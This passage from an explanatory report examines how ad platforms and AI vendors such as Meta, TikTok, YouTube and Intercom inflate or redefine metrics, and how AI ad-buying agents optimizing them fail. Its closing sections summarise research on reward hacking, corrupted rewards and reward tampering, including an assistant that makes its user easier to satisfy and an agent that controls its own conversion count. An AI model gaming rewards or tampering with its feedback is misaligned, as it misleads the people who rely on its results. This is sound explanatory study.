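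Moakler worked at Meta, and a funding note to *Close Enough?* discloses that Gordon and Zettelmeyer were part-time Facebook employees to gain access to the data. Meta may welcome the conclusion that advertisers need experiments, since it offers experiments on its platform. But a company trying to sell ads would not invent a median lift of 5 percent at the bottom of the funnel. A more serious limit is that every advertiser in the study had chosen to run a large experiment, and others may get different results.

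### Why these errors are not the dashboard's errors

Both Facebook studies tested statistical estimates of what the ads caused. A dashboard in its standard settings doesn't show such estimates, and neither study tested the ROAS that Meta shows to advertisers.

Nobody can therefore correct a dashboard with the numbers above. The error depends on the platform's rule for crediting purchases to ads, which the studies did not examine. Dividing 83 by 29, for instance, does not show that Meta's reported returns are about three times too high. Suppose a campaign has a lift of 5 percent, so that the ads caused 5 of every 105 purchases by people who got the ad. A platform that took credit for all 105 would overstate the ads' effect by a factor of 21. If it counted only purchases within seven days of a click, it would leave out many of the 100 that would have happened anyway, and perhaps some of the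 5 as well.

Some readers have missed this distinction. *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x* (Rijo, 2026) covers an essay by Karan Dhir, who runs ad measurement at the biotechnology company Genentech. Dhir sensibly advises buyers to treat randomized lift results as evidence and modeled estimates only as operating data. But his essay's title, "Facebook Proved Its Own Ad Measurement Wrong", overstates the research.

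The studies show that selection is strong on a platform like Facebook, and that even very rich data can't reliably remove it. This is good reason to distrust a figure that makes no correction for selection. Measuring the size of the dashboard's error would require comparing credited sales with the results of an experiment on the same ads.

### What happened when eBay switched off its search ads

eBay made a comparison of this kind in 2012. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe a series of experiments in which the company stopped buying search ads and watched what happened to its traffic and sales. Nosko and Tadelis worked for eBay at the time.

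The first experiments tested ads on brand keywords, which are searches that include the company's name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012 eBay stopped advertising on these searches on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but continued on Google for comparison. Free search results replaced 99.5 percent of the lost ad clicks, because people who typed "ebay" already wanted to go to eBay. In January 2013 eBay repeated the test in a randomly chosen half of Germany's 16 states and found no measurable effect on sales.

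Searches such as "used gibson les paul" were a harder test, because someone looking for a guitar may not think of eBay. The company bid on more than 100 million of these non-brand keywords. For 60 days it stopped all of this bidding on Google in 68 of the 210 U.S. media markets and continued in the rest. eBay drew candidate markets at random, then used an algorithm to form two groups with similar sales histories, so the assignment was not purely random.

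Attributed sales in the 68 markets fell by more than 72 percent. eBay attributed a sale to Google's ads if the customer bought something within 24 hours of clicking on one, a much stricter rule than Google's current default of 30 days. Total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimate that the ads had been adding 0.66 percent to sales, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the sales missing from the attribution report therefore still took place, with customers reaching eBay another way, often through ordinary search results or by going there directly.

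The ads brought in new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. But most of the attributed sales and most of the cost came from frequent buyers, on whom the ads had no detectable effect. An attribution report counts a regular customer who clicks on an ad out of convenience as a success, even though she was the least likely to need it.

Blake and colleagues calculate a return on investment of minus 63 percent, meaning each dollar spent on the ads brought in about 37 cents of revenue. Their margin of error runs from minus 124 to minus 3 percent, which excludes breaking even. When they regressed sales on ad spending, as was common in the industry, they got a return of 4,173 percent, or 1,632 percent after adjusting for region and date. They also cite an experiment in which display ads raised searches related to a brand by 5.4 percent,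 while a regression on observational data gave an increase of 871 percent or more.

The figure of minus 63 percent is less certain than its margin of error suggests. eBay wouldn't disclose its real revenue and spending in the test markets, so the calculation uses public numbers, including an estimate that it spent $51 million a year on search ads. The calculation also covers only short-term returns.

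eBay was an extreme case because almost everyone had heard of it. Ju, Zhao and Aral (2025), in *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps*, review later experiments with search ads. When the car-shopping site Edmunds repeated the brand-keyword test, ordinary search results recovered less than half of the lost traffic. Two other studies put the share that ads had taken from free traffic at around 37 percent. Search ads probably do more for a small boot shop than for eBay, but these results suggest that some of the credited sales would still have come for free.

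### Direct comparisons from 2024 to 2026

TikTok, in its role as an advertiser, has published one of the clearest recent comparisons. It pays for ads to attract new users, and its attribution system credits a number of sign-ups to those ads each day. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by TikTok employees, checks these credited sign-ups against 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight countries or regions.

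Individual errors are available for eight comparisons, covering two ad channels in each of two markets. In every one, the attribution system credited the ads with 2.8 to 4.3 times as many new users as the experiments did, which implies that 64 to 77 percent of the credited users would have joined without the ads. If each new user is worth the same amount to TikTok, the reported return was too high by the same factor.

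This is close to a test of a dashboard, because the system counts credited conversions as a dashboard does, but it is TikTok's internal system, not a report from a company selling the ads. Li and colleagues chose the eight comparisons as representative and withheld the size of the overall error for commercial reasons. They also had a correction method to promote, and a large initial error makes a correction look more useful. In the same eight comparisons, their method brought the estimates to within 10 percent of the experimental results.

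Measured, a company that sells incrementality testing, compared platforms' reported results with those of 274 experiments for 60 large brands, according to TechIntelPro's *CTV Outperforms Meta, Google but Remains Underfunded*. Connected-television platforms underreported their results by nearly 20 percent overall. In extreme cases, reported conversions were five times too high or only a tenth of the true number.

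Of the evidence here, this bears most directly on dashboards, but it is among the weakest because Measured has an interest in advertisers believing that platform reports are unreliable and that only testing can fix them. If its numbers are roughly right, the spread between campaigns matters more than the average. Raising every television figure by about 25 percent would correct the total but leave a buyer badly wrong about many individual campaigns. The fivefold return from Rouge Care's television test could therefore be too low or too high.

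### When reported figures are too low

Several recent comparisons have found that click-based attribution gives social media ads too little credit. Meta analyzed 307 lift tests that 54 advertisers ran between March 2022 and November 2024. It found that rules such as last click undervalued its ads by a median of 31 percent, according to PPC Land's *Meta's Suite of Truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* (2025). If a lift test showed that Meta's ads had caused $100 in sales, the advertiser's attribution would typically have credited them with $69.

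Net Influencer's *TikTok Drives 2.35x Higher Return Than Reported by Traditional Attribution, Study Finds* also reports that click-based attribution understated returns in 94 percent, or 15, of the consulting firm WorkMagic's 16 lift tests on TikTok. The true return was up to 2.35 times the attributed one.

These results are consistent with eBay's. When a person discovers a product in a TikTok video and later searches for it by name, last-click attribution credits the sale to the search ad, so it tends to overstate the effect of search ads and understate the effect of the video.

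Both analyses checked attribution rules that advertisers commonly apply across all their channels, often in separate analytics software, so the 31 and 94 percent don't show that Meta's and TikTok's own dashboards understate returns. Meta's dashboard also includes view-through conversions, so it can overstate returns for the same campaign that last-click attribution undervalues. Meta also has an interest in telling advertisers that they undervalue Meta, and 16 tests is a small sample.

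The strongest independent evidence of underreporting comes from mobile games. Ju and colleagues studied a large American developer that stopped nearly all its advertising worldwide for about three weeks in 2018 or 2019. Installs without an ad click fell by 20 to 30 percent during the break. They should have risen, as eBay's free traffic did, if the ads had been credited with installs that would have happened anyway.

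The app stores' popularity charts appear to explain this. Ads lead to installs, which move a game up the charts, where other people discover it. During the break, the games' chart positions became two to three times worse. When Ju and colleagues accounted for chart position, the link between ad spending and unpaid installs disappeared.

The error in the developer's figures was smaller than the 20 to 30 percent drop in unpaid installs suggests. Over the full 500 days of data, each $100 of advertising was associated with 32.3 installs credited to ads and 2.2 that were not, so the credited number was about 6 percent too low. The pause in advertising implies a larger gap, perhaps 12 to 17 percent, given that unpaid installs made up about 40 percent of the total. Neither estimate comes from a randomized holdout. The developer stopped its ads everywhere at once, which left no comparison group,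 and it had spent more than usual in the weeks before.

An ordinary holdout would have missed this effect, however. People in the holdout don't get the ads, but they see the same charts as everyone else, and some install the game because the ads have pushed it up those charts. The experiment counts these installs as ones that would have happened without advertising, so it underestimates what the ads caused.

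## What has gone wrong with self-reported audience figures and vendor dashboards?

Ad platforms also report figures such as how many people an ad could reach or how long people watched it. These should be easier to get right than returns, because they don't require working out what an ad caused. But Facebook admitted in 2016 that it had been miscalculating one of them for two years, and advertisers have been suing the company over another since 2018. YouTube increased a third figure by openly changing its definition. Similar problems arise outside advertising, where a company that sells an AI product may also count the successes it charges for.

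### Facebook's video error

Facebook used to tell advertisers and publishers how long people watched a video on average. It defined this figure as the total time spent watching divided by the number of people who played the video. According to Engadget's *Facebook has been exaggerating ad video views for two years* (2016), Facebook actually divided the total, which included everyone's viewing time, by only the number of people who had watched for at least three seconds.

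Suppose 100 people play a video. Sixty scroll past after one second and 40 watch for 15 seconds. Together they watch for 660 seconds, an average of 6.6 seconds each. Facebook's formula counted all 660 seconds but divided them by only the 40 longer viewers, which gave an average of 16.5 seconds, longer than anyone watched. Techdirt's *Facebook Video Metrics Crossed The Line* (2016) points out that Facebook could fairly have included the short plays or left them out, as long as it did the same for both the time and the number of viewers. Leaving them out of both would have given an average of 15 seconds.

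Facebook told an ad-buying agency that it had probably overstated the average by 60 to 80 percent. The size of the error depends only on the share of plays that last three seconds or more, so an overstatement of 60 to 80 percent would mean that about 56 to 63 percent of plays lasted that long.

The error was largest for the videos that most people skipped, which means that it could change the order of two videos as well as inflate both:

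| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| People who watched for 1 second | 60 | 10 |
| People who watched longer | 40, for 15 seconds each | 90, for 12 seconds each |
| Correct average | 6.6 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| Average by Facebook's formula | 16.5 seconds | 12.1 seconds |

An agent told to run whichever video people watch longest would choose A, even though most people skipped it. Reducing every average by the same percentage wouldn't help, because the order would stay the same.

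Facebook apologized for the error and said it had not affected what advertisers paid, according to Fortune (2016). Buyers could still have lost money, for example by moving part of their budget to Facebook from a site that calculated its average correctly.

Facebook admitted that the figure was wrong, but its admission does not establish when it found out. Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics*, describes a lawsuit alleging that Facebook knew for more than a year before it told advertisers. Facebook later settled the case for $40 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. Rijo (2026) makes the general point in *Ad tech's most reliable numbers this week had to be pried out* that a settlement can end a lawsuit without establishing anything.

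### Potential Reach: people or accounts?

Potential Reach was Meta's estimate of how many people an ad could reach. Advertisers saw it in Ads Manager, the tool they use to set up campaigns, before they spent anything. For an American advertiser, the estimate started at more than 200 million people and fell as the advertiser narrowed the audience by age, location or interests.

Danielle Singer, a business owner, sued Facebook over the metric in 2018. According to MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid*, her complaint drew on a report by the Video Advertising Bureau, an industry group, which said Facebook's estimates exceeded the population in every U.S. state. Singer later left the case. The lead plaintiffs are now DZ Reserve, an online store that spent more than $1 million on Meta's ads before it closed, and Cain Maxwell, who sold firearm mounts and spent about $379.

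Their central complaint is that Meta labeled the figure as people when it was counting accounts. The appeals court ruling in the case, the Ninth Circuit's *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), explains why the two numbers differ. Some people have several accounts, some accounts belong to clubs or businesses, and both people and bots create fake ones. Meta worked to remove fakes and duplicates, and began counting only accounts that had received an ad in the previous 30 days. Even so, accounts outnumbered people throughout the period covered by the case.

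The difference matters when an advertiser plans a campaign around audience size. Suppose the boot shop wants each potential customer to get its ad twice. Meta's tool lists 1.35 million people, but it is counting accounts, which belong to only 1 million people. The shop's agent buys 2.7 million ad displays instead of the 2 million it needs. The shop spends 35 percent more than planned for that audience, and the average customer gets the ad 2.7 times.

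#### How large was the gap?

Meta and the advertisers disagree about the size of the error, and the advertisers' own figures have varied. *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, a case summary by the advertisers' law firm, Cohen Milstein, gives much higher figures than the firm's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025). Meta gives its position in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

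| Basis of the estimate | Overstatement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public research and the plaintiffs' early analysis | 200–400%, based partly on young adults in Chicago | Cohen Milstein |
| The plaintiffs' statistical expert | About 50% on average worldwide, 35–50% in the U.S., at least 10% for every advertiser | Cohen Milstein |
| An expert for Meta | Negligible for targeted campaigns | Meta |

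The plaintiffs' expert, Charles Cowan, took rates of inflation from Meta's internal documents and assumed that his national findings also applied to smaller audiences. Steven Tadelis, one of the economists who studied eBay's search ads, testified for Meta that this assumption is flawed because duplicate and fake accounts aren't spread evenly across demographic groups. If he is right, a buyer can't use a national average to correct the figure for a narrow audience, so the agent in the example would have a problem even if it knew that Meta's figure was too high.

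#### What the internal documents show

The lawsuit forced Meta to hand over internal messages, and the advertisers' trial brief quotes the most damaging ones. In one, Meta calls Potential Reach "arguably the single most important number" on the screen where advertisers create ads. Employees who opposed a proposed change that would have lowered the estimates successfully argued that it would cost too much revenue. The product manager for Potential Reach responded that this was "revenue we should have never made". Alex Schultz, then vice president of analytics, wrote that fake and duplicate accounts made up more than 10 percent of Meta's overall count of people, so its reach figures had to be off by at least that much.

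Lawyers who want to win a fraud case chose these passages, and the surrounding conversations might make some of them look less damaging. The trial judge, James Donato, had less reason to be selective. In a 2022 order that Meta attached to its petition, he wrote that several documents show Meta knew the estimate did not accurately reflect the number of people its ads could reach. He also wrote that Meta knew advertisers often used it to plan budgets. But he was deciding whether advertisers could sue as a group, and he stressed that proving their claims at trial was a separate matter.

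Meta's main defense is that it always presented Potential Reach as an estimate. From September 2017 it told advertisers that the figures were "not designed to match population or census estimates", and in June 2020 it added that they depended on how many accounts each person used. Meta also argues that many advertisers gave little attention to the number, and that none paid for it. Advertisers paid for ads that ran, and could follow the results as they came in.

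The plaintiffs answer that the inflated estimates raised prices for everyone. Meta sells ad space by auction, so if some advertisers set larger budgets because of those estimates, their extra bids raise the price for the rest. By the plaintiffs' account, 11 million advertisers overpaid by billions of dollars in total. No jury has tested that claim, and the size of any overpayment depends on how strongly budgets respond to the estimates, which the plaintiffs measured with a survey. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it means that even an agent that ignored the inflated estimates would have paid more because other buyers believed them.

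#### What the courts have decided

In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled by two votes to one that the advertisers could seek damages together as a class. Meta had argued that they couldn't, because the gap between people and accounts varied by campaign, from 10 percent to more than 50 percent by the plaintiffs' own evidence. The majority replied that the alleged misrepresentation, calling a count of accounts "people", was the same for every advertiser. It also found that neither of Meta's disclosures had corrected this, since neither made clear that Potential Reach measured accounts. Judge Danielle Forrest dissented because she thought too many questions would need separate answers for each advertiser.

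The majority described it as undisputed that Meta always expressed Potential Reach as a number of people and that the number always estimated accounts. It did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud, and it left for trial even the question of whether a reasonable advertiser would have cared about the difference.

That trial hasn't happened. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025, and Donato scheduled a jury trial for October 14. In August, Meta asked him to send most of the advertisers to arbitration, a private process in which each would have to bring its own claim. Meta's contracts had required arbitration since May 2018, but it had mentioned this only once in seven years of litigation. Donato canceled the trial date on October 6. The Northern District of California's *Order re Arbitration* (2025) says he did so because of the federal government shutdown, whereas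 Cohen Milstein attributes it to an appeal by Meta.

In the same December 2025 order, Donato ruled that Meta had waived its right to arbitration by waiting so long. Meta appealed. As of April 2026 the appeals court had not set a date for arguments, according to MediaPost, and the law firm's timeline listed no further ruling in late November. The fraud claim is therefore still an allegation, like the claim about taxes and shipping in Meta's Shops ads, although it is well established that Meta presented counts of accounts as counts of people.

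Much of what outsiders know about Potential Reach comes from the lawsuit. Rijo sees this as part of a pattern in which courts do work that advertisers once expected of auditors and industry committees. In September 2026, for example, a court filing by The New York Times and other publishers revealed Microsoft's own measurements of how often people clicked through to websites. For some sites, the rate was as much as 94 percent lower in Microsoft's AI chat product than in its ordinary search results. Litigation can expose figures that a company would rather keep private, but Rijo calls it slow, expensive and partial. An advertiser that noticed a problem with Potential Reach in 2018 would still be waiting for a verdict, which is too slow for an agent that has to set tomorrow's budget.

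### When a new definition raises the count

A platform can also raise a figure by openly changing how it counts. On March 31, 2025, YouTube began counting a view each time a Short (a video of up to three minutes) starts to play or replays. Previously, someone had to watch for a certain number of seconds before a view counted. YouTube announced the change and kept the old count under the name "engaged views".

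Suppose the boot shop posts Shorts of its new models, and viewers behave exactly the same way in March and April:

| | March 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Times a Short started to play | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Plays long enough to count under the old rule | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Views reported by YouTube | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Boots sold to viewers | 40 | 40 |
| Boots sold per 100 views | 1.0 | 0.4 |

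Using correct arithmetic, an agent that tracks views would conclude that the audience had grown by 150 percent, and it might move money from TikTok to YouTube. An agent that tracks sales per view would, also with correct arithmetic, conclude that the videos had become much less persuasive, and it might replace them. An agent asked to find the cheapest views would correctly calculate that the cost of a view had fallen by 60 percent.

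Engadget's *YouTube is changing how it calculates views for Shorts* notes that the new rule brings YouTube closer to TikTok and Instagram, which may make it easier for an agent to compare the three platforms in the same month. An agent comparing March with April should use engaged views, but it can only choose them if it knows about the change, and a feed with a column labeled "views" may not mention it.

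There is little reason to suspect YouTube of using the change to overcharge anyone. According to Engadget, creators' earnings didn't change, and YouTube still tracks the older, stricter count. But a brand that pays a creator based on views could pay more for the same audience if its contract doesn't specify which count applies.

YouTube changed its totals again in April 2026, when views of image posts in the Shorts feed began to count toward the total on a channel's page. An agent that adds up the views of a channel's videos may therefore get less than the channel's total. It couldn't assign the difference to particular posts, because YouTube doesn't show the views for individual image posts.

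### AI products that count their own successes

Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from its clients' customers. Intercom charges 99 cents for each "resolution", which sounds as if a client pays only when Fin solves a problem.

Intercom counts a conversation as a resolution if the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, for instance by typing "Ok thanks" (a "confirmed resolution"), or leaves without asking for more help (an "assumed resolution"). It does not charge if the customer asks a follow-up question or requests a person after Fin's last answer. It charges at most once per conversation, and only if Fin has given an actual answer.

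Customers leave a chat without replying for different reasons. Suppose Ana asks Fin how to return her boots, and Fin sends her a link. She may print the label and need no more help, or the link may be broken, and she closes the chat and phones the shop. Both cases count as resolutions for Fin because she left without asking for anything else in the chat.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 such conversations a month, and 300 customers thank Fin, 250 ask for a person and 450 leave without replying. Intercom counts 750 resolutions and charges $742.50, and the dashboard shows a resolution rate of 75 percent. If a third of the 450 left with their problem unsolved, Fin solved 600 problems at a cost of about $1.24 each, and the true rate is 60 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real share of unsolved problems could be much smaller, but the dashboard would show 75 percent whatever that share was.

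Some of Intercom's clients have complained about the rule. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a thread on the company's forum, one user wrote that Intercom credits Fin for conversations that time out and pass to an employee. Another replied in January 2025 that Intercom had told him it doesn't charge for an assumed resolution if the customer talks to an employee within 24 hours. The published definition doesn't mention a 24-hour period.

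Intercom has described the rule incorrectly. At an event on May 21, it told clients that a conversation would not count as a resolution if an employee replied after Fin. It corrected this in another thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, explaining that only a request for help by the customer prevents the charge. If an employee notices a poor answer, writes to the customer and solves the problem, the shop could therefore still pay Intercom for Fin's resolution. Search ads similarly got credit for eBay's regular customers, though in this case the client's own employee did the work.

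#### From resolutions to outcomes

Intercom has since expanded its charges from resolutions to "outcomes". In its announcement, Intercom defines an outcome as Fin successfully completing an action that the client set it up to perform. This can include handing a conversation to a person. On phone calls, for example, Intercom charges for a procedure that the client designed to end with a handoff, but not for a call in which the customer just asks to speak to someone.

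This is a reasonable thing to sell. A bank may want Fin to collect a customer's details before an employee makes the decision, and Intercom says the change helps clients with compliance rules of this kind. But the change makes the count less useful as a measure of saved labor. An AI agent that compared this year's outcomes with last year's resolutions could report an improvement that came from the new definition, as with YouTube's views. It could also recommend cutting staff because Fin had handled more conversations, even though employees had finished many of them.

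Fin also works in sales, where it decides whether potential customers meet the client's criteria. According to Intercom's price list, the company charges $9.99 when Fin qualifies someone and 99 cents when it disqualifies them, so Intercom earns about ten times as much when its own software qualifies a lead. This doesn't show that Fin is biased toward qualifying people, and a client would probably notice if its salespeople kept receiving hopeless leads. But an AI agent that judged Fin by the number of leads it qualified would count wrongly qualified leads as successes, and Intercom earns the higher fee on those too.

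#### Can clients check the count?

Intercom's answer to such concerns is that clients can see and review what its AI agent, Fin, has resolved. Dave Lynch, the company's vice president of engineering, makes this point in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. He also argues that charging for outcomes aligns Intercom's pricing with its clients' success. Stripe supplies the billing software for Fin, so the interview also serves as marketing for both companies.

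Lynch is partly right. Under the current rule, Intercom generally doesn't earn money from conversations in which the customer gave up on Fin and demanded a person, as it would under a fee per message. Intercom also publishes its definition, which some suppliers don't. In one week in September 2026, Rijo found ad-industry vendors publishing surveys without sample sizes and improvements in conversion rates without a baseline.

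Reviewing transcripts is good for catching wrong answers but less useful for checking assumed resolutions, because the transcript ends in the same place whether Ana printed her label or phoned the shop. The evidence is in the shop's phone records and email, or with Ana herself. The shop could look for customers who got in touch again within a week, or ask a random sample of those who left without replying whether Fin had solved their problem. An agent with access only to Fin's dashboard can't do either.

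Even an accurate count of solved problems wouldn't show how many would have been solved without Fin. Some customers would have found the returns page on their own. To measure how much work Fin saves its employees, the shop would need to compare customers who can use Fin with a holdout group who can't.

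## What happens when an agent optimizes an inflated number?

An agent that trusts inflated figures can move money from ads that work to ads that don't, while its reports show an improvement. Suppose a shop spends $5,000 on each of two ad channels. Channel A reports a return on ad spend (ROAS) of 2.5, but its ads actually generate $2.00 in sales per dollar spent. Channel B reports a ROAS of 5.0, but its ads generate only $0.80. Selection, definition or misreporting could each produce such a gap, and each would affect the agent's decision in the same way.

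| Allocation | Reported revenue | Revenue the ads caused |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 on each channel | $37,500 | $14,000 |
| All $10,000 on B | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| All $10,000 on A | $25,000 | $20,000 |

An agent told to maximize ROAS moves the whole budget to B. Reported revenue rises by a third, while the revenue the ads cause falls by 43 percent and no longer covers their cost. Putting the whole budget on A is the best choice but looks like the worst in the reports. For simplicity, the table assumes a channel's return stays the same however much the shop spends on it.

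The agent won't discover the mistake from B's dashboard, which still shows 5.0 after the move. The shop's own sales fall by $6,000, but a shop that sells $200,000 of goods in the same period could easily mistake that for a slow week.

If both platforms inflated their figures by the same proportion, their ranking would stay the same. If both doubled their figures, for example, A would report 4.0 and B 1.6, and the agent would correctly choose A. But it would still spend too much in total. Suppose the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, and has to quadruple its ad spending to double the sales its ads cause. At $1,000 a day, the ads cause $4,000 in sales. The shop keeps $2,000 of that and has $1,000 left after paying for the ads. This is the most profitable budget, because the next dollar of advertising would bring in $2 in sales, of which the shop would keep $1, the same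 amount it spent.

If the platform doubles its figures, that next dollar appears to bring in $4. The agent raises the budget until the reported return on the last dollar falls to $2, which happens at $4,000 a day. The ads then cause $8,000 in sales, which leaves the shop $4,000 before it pays for the ads. Paying for them takes all of it, so the shop makes no profit from the ads even though the agent picked the right channel.

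### Goodhart's law

Both examples illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and advertising offers an example of each:

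- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some error, so the highest scores tend to include large errors. The campaign with the best reported ROAS is probably good, but probably not as good as it looks.
- Extremal: the measure follows the goal in the usual range but not at the extremes. A ROAS of 3 may reflect decent ads, while a ROAS of 30 more likely means that the ads went to people who were already buying.
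- Causal: the measure and the goal rise together, but raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Loyal customers click on many ads and buy a lot, yet showing them more ads may not sell anything more.
- Adversarial: another party games the measure, for example by choosing a definition that attracts budget.

How much damage an error does depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a simple equation:

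M = G + ξ

Here G is the true goal, such as the return a campaign's ads cause. M is the measure, such as the reported ROAS, and ξ is the error. If the goal and the errors both follow a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare, picking campaigns with higher scores keeps helping, though by less and less. If extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, being more selective eventually makes the results worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimization is useless and "strong" when it is harmful.

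A shop with 100 campaigns could run into the strong version. Suppose 98 of them have accurate ROAS figures, spread evenly between 1 and 3. The other two are remarketing campaigns with a reported ROAS of 12 and a true ROAS of 0.5. If the agent funds all 100 equally, the average true return is about 2.0. If it funds only the 50 with the highest reported figures, the average rises to 2.4. If it funds only the top two, which are the remarketing campaigns, the average falls to 0.5.

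El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for errors of this kind. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting less than about the top 49 percent of options can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. So a reported ROAS can closely follow the true return across an account and still be a bad guide to which campaign is best.

The rule assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values. In advertising, the errors are often largest where the true values are smallest. At eBay, for example, the ads got the most credit for sales to regular customers, whom they affected least. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that when the error depends on the goal, optimizing the measure can do unlimited harm, though an advertiser can't lose more than it spends.

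AI researchers call related failures "reward hacking." *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), following earlier work, defines it as optimizing an imperfect measure in a way that lowers the expected result on the true goal. Moving the whole budget to channel B fits that definition, although the agent followed its instructions and deceived nobody.

### When the platform learns from the agent's signals

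The platform's delivery system also optimizes, so the inflated figures can change as the agent reacts to them. The shop or its agent chooses which event counts as a conversion and reports each one, and the delivery system looks for more people likely to produce it. The number of conversions rises, the agent sees a better return and raises the budget, and the delivery system gets more data to learn from. If the event is a poor stand-in for a sale, each round can move the ads further from people who will buy.

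Google's *Retailer best practices for AI-powered Performance Max campaigns* describes Performance Max, an automated campaign type that places ads across Google's services, as "goal-based", with the advertiser supplying the goals. The furniture brand James & James sold too few pieces for the system to learn from purchases, according to AdExchanger's *James & James Is Using MMM To Keep Its AI-Based Ad Buying ‘Honest’*. A Google representative suggested using additions to the shopping cart instead, because they are more common.

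The campaign then produced many cart additions. Some came through apps in Google's Play Store that generated them with bots or attracted people who weren't looking for furniture. Performance Max sent more ads to these apps because they produced the cart additions the advertiser had asked for. The reported ROAS was solid, but the sales didn't materialize.

A campaign can have a good ROAS without sales because an advertiser can assign a dollar value to any conversion. If one cart in five leads to a $100 order, $20 per cart addition is a sensible value. A $1,000 campaign that produces 50 cart additions and ten orders then has a reported ROAS of 1, which is correct. If the delivery system finds sources that produce 250 cart additions but only five orders for the same money, the reported ROAS rises to 5 even though actual sales have halved.

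James & James had a related problem on Meta that didn't involve bots. It had set how much it would pay for a visit from someone considering a couch. Meta delivered real furniture shoppers, but many were probably going to buy something cheaper elsewhere, perhaps at Ikea. The badly chosen goal also affected the next campaigns, because the brand paid for more ads to follow these visitors around the web and Meta used the visitors as a model for finding similar people.

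The brand moved its Meta spending from automated Advantage+ campaigns to ones it controlled manually. It kept using Performance Max but supervised it more closely. Eric Tilbury of Inuvo, the advertising technology company that helped with the analysis, told AdExchanger that such errors often go unfixed because the ROAS looks good and nobody wants to change the campaign.

Inuvo is also an interested party, because it supplied the statistical model behind the finding that the platforms' figures were too high, and it sells the ad targeting that James & James later adopted. In its own case study, Inuvo reports that the brand's ROAS rose 94 percent in a year, but that figure has the same weaknesses as any other ROAS. The cart additions are better evidence than the model, because a shop can compare them with its own orders.

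### Learning from corrupted rewards

A cleverer agent might realize that the figures are unreliable and try to work out the truth. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) investigates when this is possible. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and learns from a numerical reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which the designers care about, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and its effect can differ in each state, or situation the agent can be in.

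In one of their examples, an agent playing a boat-racing game found that it could score points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Its observed reward was high, but it lost every race. For an ad-buying agent, a state could be a budget allocation, the true reward could be what the ads cause, and the observed reward could be the ROAS on the dashboard.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent cannot learn the true reward if any true reward and any corruption of it are possible. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an ideal agent that knows the truth. Without further assumptions, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

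For example, the two ad channels' reported returns of 2.5 and 5.0 fit equally well whether A truly returns 2.0 and B returns 0.8, or A returns 0.8 and B returns 2.0. An agent that has only the reports must act the same way in both cases. However it divides its money, its true returns in the two cases add up to $2.80 per dollar spent, so any change that raises its return in one case lowers it by the same amount in the other.

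An agent can know that the figures may be wrong and still have this problem. Everitt and colleagues also analyze an agent that considers every possible explanation of its observations, weighs each by its probability and aims for the highest true reward. Even when only a few states are corrupt, this agent sometimes does almost as badly as possible, because the state that looks best to it is corrupt.

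These are worst cases, and a real buyer usually knows something about the likely errors, though that knowledge has to come from a source other than the reported figure. For example, an agent with a record of past experiments on brand-name search ads has good reason to distrust a high ROAS on the next such campaign.

#### Why several sources help

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the state inflates the observed reward, the agent never receives evidence that the figure is wrong. Dashboards have the same weakness, since each platform reports on its own ads.

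Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state from elsewhere. One source that it knows to be reliable is enough. Otherwise, if at most *q* sources are corrupt, the agent can take a majority vote among more than 2*q* sources. It needs three sources if one is corrupt and five if two are.

The vote works only if most sources are accurate, and in advertising the sources often share an error. A shop might use Meta's dashboard, a monthly report from its ad agency and a separate analytics program. If the agency copies Meta's numbers and the analytics program credits sales by a similar rule, all three could agree on a figure that is far too high. A randomized holdout is closer to a reliable source.

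When no better source is available, an agent can limit the damage by optimizing less aggressively. Quantilization, for example, picks at random from the options with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. In the shop with 100 campaigns, choosing at random among the ten campaigns with the highest reported returns gives an average true return of about 2.4, compared with 0.5 from the top two. Everitt and colleagues prove that this works well when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. It may therefore suit an agent choosing among hundreds of keywords, but it helps little when the choice is between two platforms.

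### When the other side does the tampering

Much AI safety research on false rewards concerns agents that tamper with their own feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that aims for high satisfaction ratings and learns to make its user easier to satisfy. An ad-buying agent could do something similar if it controlled the conversion count. On X, an agent that sets up the tracking pixel can control that count.

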